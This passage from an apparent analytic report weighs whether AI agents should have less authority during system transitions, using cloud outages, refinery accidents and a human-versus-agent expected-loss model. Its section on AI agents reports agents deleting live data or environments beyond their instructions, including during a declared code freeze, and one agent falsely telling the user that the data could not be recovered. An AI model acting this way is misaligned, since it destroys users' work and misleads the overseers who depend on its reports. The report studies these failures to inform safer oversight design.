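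Govindan and colleagues' data also include many failures that happened during an operation but were not attributed to it. The researchers assign each failure to the data plane (the equipment that carries traffic), the control plane (the software that chooses routes) or the management plane, which covers failures they could attribute to an operation in progress. The failures are spread about evenly across the three planes, so roughly a third are attributed to operations, although operations were in progress during two-thirds. For the unattributed failures to have overlapped with operations purely by chance, elements would have to be under operation about 52% of the time. In a network of 100 elements, each of the 58 weekly operations would have to last more than six days.

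A better explanation is that operations contributed to many failures that Govindan and colleagues put in other categories. In one case, workers took a router out of service to re-cable its power. The standby took over too slowly, two controllers both acted as primary, and a software bug then left the switches with wrong routes. Govindan and colleagues classify this as a data-plane failure. They do the same when a link broke during maintenance that spare links should have made safe. The maintenance didn't break the link, but it left the network with less spare capacity when the link broke.

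The hardest faults to count are those introduced during a transition that cause a failure only later. Liu and colleagues describe a database migration during which a program misread the new format and skipped some switches when it sent out configurations. Nothing failed until another program upgraded the switches' software, and the new version could not interpret the old configuration on the skipped switches. Google's safeguards halted the upgrade before it broke more switches. An analyst who classified failures by timing would have blamed the upgrade rather than the migration. If the old configuration had instead caused trouble during a busy evening, the analyst would have recorded a failure in steady operation.

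An agent would need a different restriction in each case. If changes cause outages, it makes sense to limit which changes the agent may start. If operations reduce the system's reserves, the agent should avoid unrelated actions on the same equipment until the work is finished. Neither limit helps when a change has planted a fault that appears later, because by then the transition is over and the system looks steady. In that case, a record of recent changes would help the agent more than any test of whether the system is in transition.

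### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Some outages continue after the event that started them has ended. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues grouped several known kinds of these outages under the name "metastable failures". In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues describe the failed state as a permanent overload in which the system completes very little useful work.

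Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some background activity cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, and the customers' programs send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the background activity stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and the programs keep resending them.

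If resending can at most double the load, this service is sure to recover by itself only when its ordinary load is below 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally until a large enough shock overloads it. Bronson and colleagues call this the vulnerable state, and operators choose to run in it because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

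The size and length of the shock matter too. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with unanswered requests resent every four steps. The server recovered from one surge in demand, but after a more severe one its backlog grew without limit. They trace such failures to components that disturb one another as each acts to restore its own normal state. They consider overload only one form of the problem. At a large gaming platform, the problem was that the number of active servers kept oscillating.

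Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 probable metastable failures, to which they added one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Resent requests sustained more than half of the cases. Outages with a reported length most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. These outages were bad enough for a company to publish a report, so they don't show how common metastable failures are.

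Deliberate changes are a less common trigger here than in Google's figures. Going by the triggers Huang and colleagues list, eight of the 21 public cases began at least partly with a configuration change, a deployment, a restart, maintenance or a capacity increase. About ten involved a surge in load, and some had both. An agent that became cautious only during scheduled changes would have had no warning in many of these cases.

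Metastable failures are also evidence that holding back can be unsafe. They continue after the original trigger has gone, so waiting doesn't end them. In over 55% of the cases, operators reduced the load directly by throttling or dropping requests, and others restarted servers. An agent limited to small, reversible actions could do little of this. But Huang and colleagues warn that changing code or configuration without understanding the failure can make it worse. An agent that restarts servers or resends commands on its own might also help keep the failure going.

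Recognising the regime is also difficult. The failed state can be quite stable, so a detector that looks for changing values may find none once the collapse is over. Before the collapse, a vulnerable service looks healthy. Spare capacity would be a more useful measurement, and a rule could reduce the agent's authority when spare capacity runs low, whether or not anyone is making a change. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an engineer can combine queueing models and simulations to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

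These problems also occur outside computing. Brooker (2021), an engineer who welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper, objected that it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

### Outages of AI services

Two Microsoft studies are about services that run generative AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers severe incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. It reports only percentages because Microsoft withheld the counts. Infrastructure problems caused 27% of the incidents, configuration problems 25%, code bugs 22%, customers' incorrect use 14% and operators' errors 13%.

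The share of incidents due to change depends on which figure one uses. Configuration updates caused 6.4% of the incidents. Engineers ended 15.2% by rolling back a deployment or a configuration, which is a remedy for incidents triggered by a change. In 26%, the main symptom was that a model or its computing resources failed to deploy, so a transition had failed even if it damaged nothing already running. Many of those deployments belonged to customers. All three percentages refer to the same set of incidents, and all are far below 70%.

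Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs large language models. Failures of the software that runs the models account for 94 incidents, infrastructure for 31, model configuration for 25 and operational problems for six. Only two of those six, about 1% of all the incidents, are labeled as having happened during a rollout.

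Rollouts may have contributed to more incidents than the study's labels show, because the engineers gave each incident only one label. Where several causes applied, they chose the one that came first in the incident summary, so a rollout that used up a machine's memory could count as a failure of the model-running software. The infrastructure group includes about eight incidents with faulty deployment templates, and most of the configuration group involved missing or incorrect message headers, errors the company has since tried to catch before release. The study doesn't report how many of these incidents coincided with a rollout.

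Even so, capacity shortages seem to matter more in this service than in Google's general figures. Timeouts and exhausted resources account for about 65 of the 156 incidents, and demand was growing quickly. The study also has some evidence in favour of waiting. In 75 incidents, nearly half, the engineers only monitored, which was the option for problems that were temporary or corrected themselves. An agent without authority to act would have done no harm in those cases, provided it could tell them from an overload that would never clear.

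Larger collections of incident reports may follow. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) is a work-in-progress paper on using language models to extract data from these reports. More reports would make the counts of outages better, but the number of changes that went well would still be missing.

### How this compares with the evidence from plants

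On timing alone, the plant evidence is stronger than the software evidence. Continuous plants start up and shut down so rarely that their incident rate per hour is almost certainly higher during those periods than in steady operation. A cluster network, however, could be in transition for about a tenth of the time or nearly all of it, depending on whether repairs count. The plant figures come from insurers, regulators and researchers in several countries, while the main software figures come from Google's and Microsoft's studies of their own systems. Google's 103 network post-mortems may also be among the thousands in its appendix.

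Software outages provide better evidence about causes than plant accidents do, because engineers can often rerun a failed change but can't rerun a refinery fire. Corrosion and other decay cause many plant accidents during steady running, however carefully people operate the plant. Hardware triggered only 2% of the outages in Google's appendix, probably because spare machines take over when one breaks. Far more began with actions by people or their programs, so an agent's restraint could in principle prevent a larger share of software outages than of plant accidents.

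Software companies could also measure the relative rate more easily than plants can. Their systems can automatically log when every change starts and ends, and many changes are close to controlled experiments. Govindan and colleagues describe how Google might install new switch software on 0.1% of the switches in a small cluster, watch them for several days, and then extend the release in stages. Because updated and unchanged switches run side by side during the same hours, comparing their failure rates would not require guessing exposure. None of these studies reports that comparison.

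## Case reports of accidents during transitions

Individual cases can help show how a transition leads to harm and whether an agent with less authority would have prevented it, which accident counts do not show. The plant accidents and the cloud outage below are documented in detailed investigations or the company's own account. The record on AI agents is thinner and consists mostly of social media posts, press reports and company replies.

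### A start-up at Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a distillation column, the raffinate splitter, after a month of maintenance. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the start-up almost minute by minute.

The column was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The night shift began filling the column at 2:15 a.m. The written procedure called for a reading of 50%, but operators usually went higher because the level had swung sharply in earlier start-ups and losing the level could damage the furnace. This time they stopped at a reading of 99%, when the liquid was already above the transmitter's range. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed on for the rest of the start-up, but an independent alarm set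 slightly higher never sounded. The crew then paused the start-up, which the procedure didn't provide for, and the operator who had filled the column went home early. The logbook entry for the next shift read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

The day shift resumed at 9:51 a.m. After a muddled exchange about which storage tanks were full, the control board operator believed he should not send the heavy product to storage, so he kept the outlet valve shut. For about three hours, feed entered at 20,000 barrels a day and almost nothing flowed out, while the furnace heated the contents. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was at 48 metres, but the transmitter showed 2.4 metres.

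Pressure in the column rose at 12:41. The operators thought the cause was overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups, so they vented gas, cut the fuel and began to open the outlet valve. They were right to open the valve, but they did so three hours late, and it probably hastened the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the column passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the cold upper part of the column heated quickly and its contents swelled. The level kept rising even though the column now held less material than a few minutes earlier. At 1:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, and its weight forced open the relief valves, which led to an old vent stack with no flare to burn off what came out. Flammable liquid shot from the stack, and the vapour exploded at 1:20. All the dead were contractors in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

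Everyone at Texas City knew that the unit was starting up. BP's guidelines described start-ups as especially hazardous and called for experienced people to assist. The refinery also required senior managers to confirm before a start-up that the equipment worked and that non-essential staff had left the area, but nobody carried out this review. A supervisor told technicians to stop checking alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. The only supervisor on the shift with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency. That left one operator, who had worked 29 days in a row, running three units. BP estimated that this job took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when all three were steady.

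Recognising the transition was therefore not enough, because the rules for it worked only if people chose to follow them. An external limit could have kept the feed pump off until somebody had tested both alarms, or stopped it whenever the outlet stayed shut for long. An AI agent restricted to giving advice would have relied on the same faulty transmitter.

### A standby heat exchanger at Geismar, 2013

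The Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, had a distillation column with two reboilers heated by hot water. Originally both ran together, and a relief valve on top of the column protected them from excess pressure. In 2001 Williams added valves so that crews could clean one reboiler while the other ran. Shutting those valves cut the idle reboiler off from the relief valve. Williams reviewed the hazards of the change only after the plant was running with the new valves, and the reviewers missed this danger.

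By 13 June 2013, Reboiler B had been on standby for 16 months. Liquid propane had got in, perhaps through a leaking valve, but staff thought the vessel contained nitrogen, and it had no instrument to show the propane. That morning staff noticed that the flow of hot water through Reboiler A had been falling for a day. An operations supervisor suspected a build-up of dirt, told colleagues they might need to switch reboilers, and went to find the operations manager, who was unavailable. According to the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), the supervisor then "likely" opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B. The heated propane expanded with no outlet, and the vessel burst about three minutes later. The supervisor and an operator died, and 167 people reported injuries.

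It isn't certain that a switchover had begun. Marsh (2023), a refining consultant (not the insurance broker), writes in the summary *Propylene Fractionator Reboiler Shell Rupture* that the supervisor opened the valves to prepare for one. The CSB describes the supervisor as still investigating the water system, with a switch only under discussion. In the CSB's account, the column was running steadily, and the transition involved one vessel for three minutes. An agent that judged the operating state from the column's temperatures and flows would have seen steady operation with a slight fall in water flow.

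Restricting an agent to small, reversible actions would not have prevented this accident. Opening a water valve is among the smallest and most reversible plant operations, but there were only three minutes to reverse it. Requiring a second person's approval would have forced a pause, but a colleague who also believed the vessel held nitrogen might well have approved. A better limit would have been to keep the hot-water valves locked unless the reboiler had an open path to a relief valve.

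After the Geismar accident, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute to define "standby" and "out-of-service" as equipment statuses and to specify pressure-relief requirements for each, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. Each piece of equipment would then have its own operating regime, which fits the accident better than a single label for the whole plant.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

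AWS's Northern Virginia region had a failure that lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers repaired the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but recovery took almost 12 hours more.

The fault was in automation that keeps the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One program regularly writes a new plan for the addresses. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it worked through its old plan, another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old plan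 as outdated, which left the service with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the damage.

By any ordinary definition, the service was in its steady state when this happened. The programs were doing a routine job, with no upgrade or migration under way. An agent that reduced its authority only during transitions would have had no reason to reduce it here. The useful restrictions would have been permanent: repeating the check immediately before each write and never deleting the plan in use. Shajari's numbered states of authority, described earlier, address the similar problem of an action going ahead on an expired approval.

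Recovery was clearly a transition, and it failed in several places. AWS rents out virtual machines, and the system that starts them holds a temporary lease on each physical server. Many leases had expired during the database failure. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded even though the database was working again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14. By 5:28 the system had renewed every lease.

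New virtual machines could then start, but another backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks removed some of these machines from service because they were unreachable without the settings, then restored them when they passed the next check. The checks became overloaded and began removing healthy capacity too. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which solved the problem. Elsewhere, failed health checks led AWS's automation to shut down machines when it could not reliably start replacements.

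This incident offers evidence for reducing authority during a transition, though it involved simple automation and not an AI agent. The health checks did harm during recovery by applying a rule that works well in the steady state. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when such checks fail. This restricts how widely the automation can act without turning it off. However, the lease problem needed broad, disruptive action, and an agent that could only wait or make small changes would have left the system stuck.

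### Incidents involving AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose product builds software from a user's instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent deleted the live database anyway, and Fortune (2025) reported that this violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

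The agent's messages afterwards are poor evidence of what went wrong. It wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, which was false. Vanlightly relates that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists the incident.

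A freeze is an unusual operating state because its purpose is to prevent changes to the system, but this is the clearest available case of an agent that knew about a special operating state and had instructions for it. The instructions failed because the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. The separation applies whether or not anyone has declared a freeze, and it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Replit also promised to make the freeze command effective.

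The outage at Amazon in December 2025 is more contested. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the service's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called it user error, saying that Kiro normally requests authorisation, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also described the event as very limited, affecting one service in part of mainland China.

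These versions are compatible, since the agent could have chosen a drastic remedy and the permissions could have allowed it to carry that remedy out. It matters for regime-awareness that nobody has said the service was already in transition when the agent acted. Deleting and rebuilding the environment was itself the transition. Amazon responded in part by requiring a second engineer to review changes to live systems before they are made, which would catch this kind of action in any regime.

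At least one incident happened outside a transition. Vanlightly describes how Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out.

| | Replit | Kiro | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime beforehand | Declared code freeze | Apparently steady | Casual use, no known transition |
| Instructions about the regime | Change nothing without approval | None reported | None needed |
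| What the agent could do | Delete live data | Delete and rebuild a live environment | Delete the user's files |
| Restriction that would have stopped it | No write access to live data | A second person's approval before deletion | The user's approval before deletion |

An agent that held back whenever it detected a transition would probably not have prevented any of the three incidents. In the Replit case, the agent already had information about the transition, and in the other two there was no transition to detect until the agent acted. A permanent restriction on deletion would have prevented all three. Three incidents are very few, but they suggest that for actions this destructive, the action itself matters more than whether the system is in transition.

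### The outages of November 2026

Transitions still bring down systems that no agent is running, as a series of outages in November 2026 illustrates. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI or agents.

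Published explanations link three of the seven to a deliberate change. Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft cited a failure during a server upgrade and traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. If so, one transition introduced the fault and a later one exposed it, as with Google's database migration. The explanations for the other four are too vague to classify. JPMorgan's "software bug", for example, could have arrived in an update the week before or have been there for years.

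An NSA network for classified information went down on 17 November during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said engineers had been installing security patches after an alert about PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and some systems did "not come back up" as expected. AI had helped to find the PHP flaws. AI can therefore increase the number of transitions even when it operates no systems, because thousands of organisations must patch and restart their systems for each flaw it finds. But an agent that delayed or refused a patch because patching is a transition would leave the system open to attackers using the same flaw.

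### How transitions do harm

One way instruments fail during transitions is by continuing to give believable readings outside the conditions they were designed for. Once liquid completely covers a level transmitter like the one at Texas City, the reading depends on the liquid's density and no longer on its height. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell from 97% to 78% while the column was filling. The operator expected the reading to fall because, in his experience, the level dropped as a column warmed up.

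A simple calculation would have exposed the error. At 20,000 barrels a day, the column received about 415,000 litres between 9:51 and 12:59, when liquid began to leave. The outflow meter was also wrong, and showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a closed valve. Subtracting that false outflow still leaves about 330,000 litres in the column, but the part of the column below the top of the transmitter's range holds only about 30,000. No screen showed the two flows together, and the procedure did not tell the operator to compare them. An AI agent could easily make this comparison without any authority over the plant, and doing so would probably have helped more than any cut in the agent's permissions.

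AWS's health checks had a similar weakness. A failed check normally means that a machine is broken, but during the recovery it could also mean that a new machine's network settings were delayed. An agent that uses such signals to tell which regime a system is in will be wrong when they are, so it needs to know when each signal is valid.

Protections are also more likely to be missing in a transition. At Geismar, the valves that made cleaning possible also cut the reboiler off from its relief valve. At Texas City, BP knew before the start-up that the level transmitter needed repair but postponed the work until afterwards. Even a working alarm can stop being useful. The high-level alarm on the Texas City column had been on for more than 50 hours in total over 19 start-ups, so operators had good reason to regard it as normal. In its safety digest on start-ups and shutdowns, the CSB warns against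 bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting. One of its cases is a 2008 explosion that killed two people at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, which was restarting with a new control system before anyone had tested and calibrated the equipment.

The AWS case complicates this, because engineers had to disable a safeguard to recover. Automatically removing unhealthy machines protects the system in the steady state, but during the recovery it took away capacity that customers needed. A rule that an agent must never switch off a safeguard would have prevented the correct action. The rule would still be sensible for most plants, where safeguards usually prevent explosions rather than service slowdowns.

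Another recurring problem is that people are unfamiliar with the work a transition requires. The Texas City unit started up about four times a year, and the operator at the control board had done it four times in five years. With so little practice to correct it, the written procedure no longer matched what crews did. AWS's engineers had no procedure for restoring the leases, and Williams had not written one for the work its supervisor was doing. A failed start-up can also leave a plant in a condition that nobody has seen before. At a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, an abandoned start-up sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic into a waste vessel. The plastic foamed, hardened and blocked the vent. Twelve hours later, workers opened the cover and the pressure behind it killed three of them.

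An AI agent may have read far more procedures than any operator, but it would have just as little evidence about these transitional states. Its developers could test it on thousands of ordinary incidents and still know little about how it behaves halfway through an abandoned start-up.

In most of these accidents, somebody also acted on a false belief about the state of the equipment. Staff at Geismar believed the reboiler held nitrogen. In Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, workers had shut down a distillation column five weeks earlier and thought it was isolated. Steam was leaking through closed valves and heating 1,200 gallons of a chemical left inside, which eventually exploded and injured three people. In both cases, calling the equipment "standby" seems to have encouraged people to stop checking. Yet the check at Geismar could have been very easy. Staff had filled the reboiler with nitrogen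 at about 50 pounds per square inch, and propane at that day's temperature would have pushed the pressure to at least 124, a difference the CSB notes a pressure gauge could have revealed.

An agent can hold the same false belief if it relies on a database label or an earlier shift's notes. Asking a person for approval helps only if that person has better information. It may be better to require a new measurement than a person's approval before an agent acts on equipment that has been idle or under repair.

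### Why cases cannot establish a rate

These cases can't show that transitions are more dangerous than steady operation. They come mostly from a search for accidents in transitions, and investigators don't write long reports about uneventful restarts. Reports of incidents with AI agents have the same bias, because a migration that an agent completes without trouble rarely attracts the attention online that a deleted database does. Agents also work mostly in or around transitions, so many of their failures would happen there even if transitions were no more dangerous.

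Texas City is unusual because the CSB recovered the records of earlier start-ups. The unit had 19 start-ups in five years, including the fatal one. One explosion in 19 is a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 26%. Even that interval is misleading, because the CSB examined the records only because the unit had exploded. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, had used a better method. It analysed 15 years of operations at its units and concluded in 1996 that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal running.

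The same records show how easily a case report can exaggerate the importance of a cause. Operators filled the column beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups, including at least 14 of the 18 that ended without an explosion. They kept both the level and the pressure within limits in only one of the 19. An investigator who studied only the last start-up might have concluded that filling the column beyond the transmitter's range leads directly to disaster. The practice was dangerous, but it usually did no visible harm, which is probably why the crews kept doing it.

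Even a complete list of accidents would be hard to classify. Geismar counts as a switchover in Marsh's account but as troubleshooting in the CSB's. The AWS outage began in steady operation, but more than four-fifths of it was recovery, so it could support either side of the argument, depending on whether the analyst classifies it by its trigger or by its hours of disruption.

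## When reducing an agent's authority lowers the expected loss

To decide whether to restrict an agent during a transition, the operator has to compare letting it act alone with making it wait for a person during that same transition. Even an exact accident rate for transitions would not be enough to make this choice, because it only shows how transitions differ from other periods.

Four quantities matter in any given regime. Let *a* be the expected loss if the agent acts alone, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let *h* be the expected loss if a person decides, *d* the loss caused by waiting for that person, and *c* the cost of the person's attention, including any other work they neglect. All four need the same unit, such as thousands of dollars per decision. Restricting the agent lowers the expected loss only if:

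a > h + d + c

Suppose a = 4, h = 2, d = 1 and c = 0.5. Restricting the agent then lowers the expected loss from 4 to 3.5. If the loss from waiting, d, is 3 instead of 1, the restriction raises the expected loss from 4 to 5.5. The person's decisions are equally good in both cases, and the whole difference could come from how quickly they answer. If each minute of waiting adds 0.1 to the loss, d is 1 when the person answers after ten minutes and 3 when they answer after thirty. The restriction lowers the expected loss only if they answer in less than fifteen minutes.

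The value of *h* has to reflect what people actually do when an agent asks them, which may be far from their best. If an engineer approves whatever the agent proposes, *h* equals *a*, and the restriction only adds delay and work.

### Why a high accident rate is not enough

A transition may raise both *a* and *h*, because some accidents would happen whoever was in charge, such as the 41% of offshore start-up and shutdown leaks that had no operational or procedural cause. If such accidents add 10 to the expected loss, the first case becomes *a* = 14 and *h* = 12. The transition is now far more dangerous, but restricting the agent still saves 0.5.

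A transition could also make every decision riskier, which would multiply the losses. Suppose that in a steady state a = 0.4, h = 0.2, d = 0.1 and c = 0.5. Restriction would then double the expected loss, from 0.4 to 0.8, mostly because it takes up people's time (c). If a transition multiplies a, h and d by ten and leaves c unchanged, the result is the first worked case, where restriction lowers the expected loss. A high accident rate can therefore support the proposal, but only if the person was already the better decision-maker. If the agent was better, the same multiplication increases its advantage.

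Regime-awareness is useful only when the answer changes between regimes, which it probably does not for an action like deleting a live database.

Whether a person or an agent is the better decision-maker can also depend on the regime, even if neither one's skill changes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an expected-value criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. The criterion uses each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the loss from each kind of error, and the probability of a failure. In an invented example, a missed failure causes a loss of 100 and a false alarm causes a loss of 10. The agent misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of healthy cases, while the person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases.

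| | Expected loss if 1% of cases are failures | Expected loss if 20% are failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Person decides | 0.7 | 4.4 |

If failures are rare in the steady state and common in transitions, then given their error rates, the person should decide in the steady state and the agent in transitions, which is the reverse of the proposal. If their error rates were swapped, the proposal would be right. The choice therefore requires knowing which kinds of mistakes an agent makes as well as how many.

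### Restricting part of the agent's authority

An operator can apply the same test to each type of action separately. The table divides the second worked case, in which full restriction does not lower the expected loss, into reversible and irreversible actions. The division is invented, but it rests on the plausible assumption that the agent takes reversible actions often and quickly, so waiting for approval of those causes most of the delay.

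| | Irreversible actions | Reversible actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| *h* | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| *d* | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| *h* + *d* + *c* | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Sending only the irreversible actions to a person gives an expected loss of 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, which is lower than with full authority (4) or full restriction (5.5). The loss is lower because most irreversible actions in the example can wait, such as deleting old records after a migration. In an overload, however, most irreversible actions may be urgent, such as dropping customers' requests. An action also has to be reversible in the time available to count as reversible, and at Geismar that time was three minutes.

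Smaller steps limit how far a mistake spreads before a person or program detects it. Suppose an agent is copying records with a systematic error that would cause a loss of *a* if it reached all of them. If the agent copies in *n* batches and a check after the first batch catches the error, the loss is *a*/*n*. Each check also causes a delay that adds *t* to the loss, so the total is at most *a*/*n* + *nt*, which is smallest when *n* = √(*a*/*t*). With *a* = 4 and *t* = 0.01, the best choice is 20 batches, which reduces the total from 4 to at most 0.4. The checks don't require a person if a program can do them. However, the calculation assumes that the check always catches the error, and some steps cannot be divided, such as making a new database the authoritative source for a given record.

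A slower pace helps when effects take time to appear, as temperature changes do in a distillation column, but it does harm when the system is deteriorating on its own.

Another partial restriction changes what happens if nobody answers. On Sheridan and Verplank's widely used ten-level scale of automation, a level 5 machine acts only if a person approves, while a level 6 machine gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. The veto period caps *d*. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes simulations of an emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, but level 7, at which the machine acts first and informs people afterwards, put the least mental load on operators. So reducing *d* and reducing *c* can require different levels. If the person isn't watching, the veto gives no protection,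 and the agent has full authority after a pause.

### Stopping halfway

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time requests spiked, staff fell behind, and cars added to the congestion. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo said the cars wait until staff deal with their requests.

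The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on Waymo's data. Waymo counted 829 vehicles operating in the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number must refer to stoppages. It also reports that at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

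The delay grew so much because the wait depends on how many agents are asking at once. Suppose one employee needs a minute on average to handle a request. Under the usual assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, an agent waits two minutes on average for its answer if a request arrives every two minutes, and ten minutes if nine arrive every ten minutes. If more than one request arrives per minute, the queue keeps growing while the surge lasts. A transition that affects many agents at once can push the staff past this point, even if each request is reasonable. The waiting agents may also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

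Waymo responded by giving the cars more authority in this regime. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so the cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. In effect, Waymo has judged that *a* is now less than *h* + *d* + *c*. It has some evidence for this, since its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. But Waymo has not published how many of those crossings a person had confirmed, so the figure partly reflects the staff's decisions.

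During the outage Waymo also suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A car can wait an hour for instructions with little harm if it is parked, but not if it is in the middle of a junction. Being parked is a safe holding point, meaning a state in which the system can remain for as long as a decision may take, with its protections working, and from which it can still go forward or back.

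Total reflux is a fairly good place to pause a distillation column, because operators can then either introduce feed or turn off the heat. Someone still has to watch the column, since it is safe only while the cooling water flows. A column receiving feed with its outlet shut is a bad place to pause, because it keeps filling with liquid. In a database migration, the team can pause while both stores receive every write and the old one still serves customers, although failed writes will slowly make the two stores differ. If some customers' writes go only to the new store and others' only to the old, the records become harder to reconcile the longer the team waits.

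A holding point needs a check that the system is in the intended state, because a system can look stable without being in that state. When the night crew at the Texas City refinery paused the start-up, nothing was moving, but nobody knew the real liquid level in the column.

Cutting an agent's authority the moment it detects a transition could strand the system between two holding points. It would be better to let the agent finish or reverse the current step, using a procedure that people have already tested, and to restrict it once the system reaches a holding point. In the model, moving to a holding point reduces the loss from each minute of waiting. If that loss falls from 0.1 to 0.02 a minute, the loss from a thirty-minute wait falls from 3 to 0.6. Restriction would then lower the expected loss in the second worked case, provided that reaching the holding point adds less than the 0.9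 that restriction would save.

### When a machine should have final authority

Some transitions cannot be paused. The strongest theoretical argument against the proposal concerns such a case, in which an aircraft's engine fails as it accelerates for take-off. The pilot must either brake or take off, and doing nothing means continuing the take-off.

The standard rule uses a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Below V1 the pilot should abort, and from V1 onwards the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is hard to apply. According to Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 72 metres each second. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or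 a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

Inagaki built a probability model in which the sensor can be wrong, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. He used it to compare the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority and when the computer has it. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. In the abstract of the original 2000 paper, which contains the proof, Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

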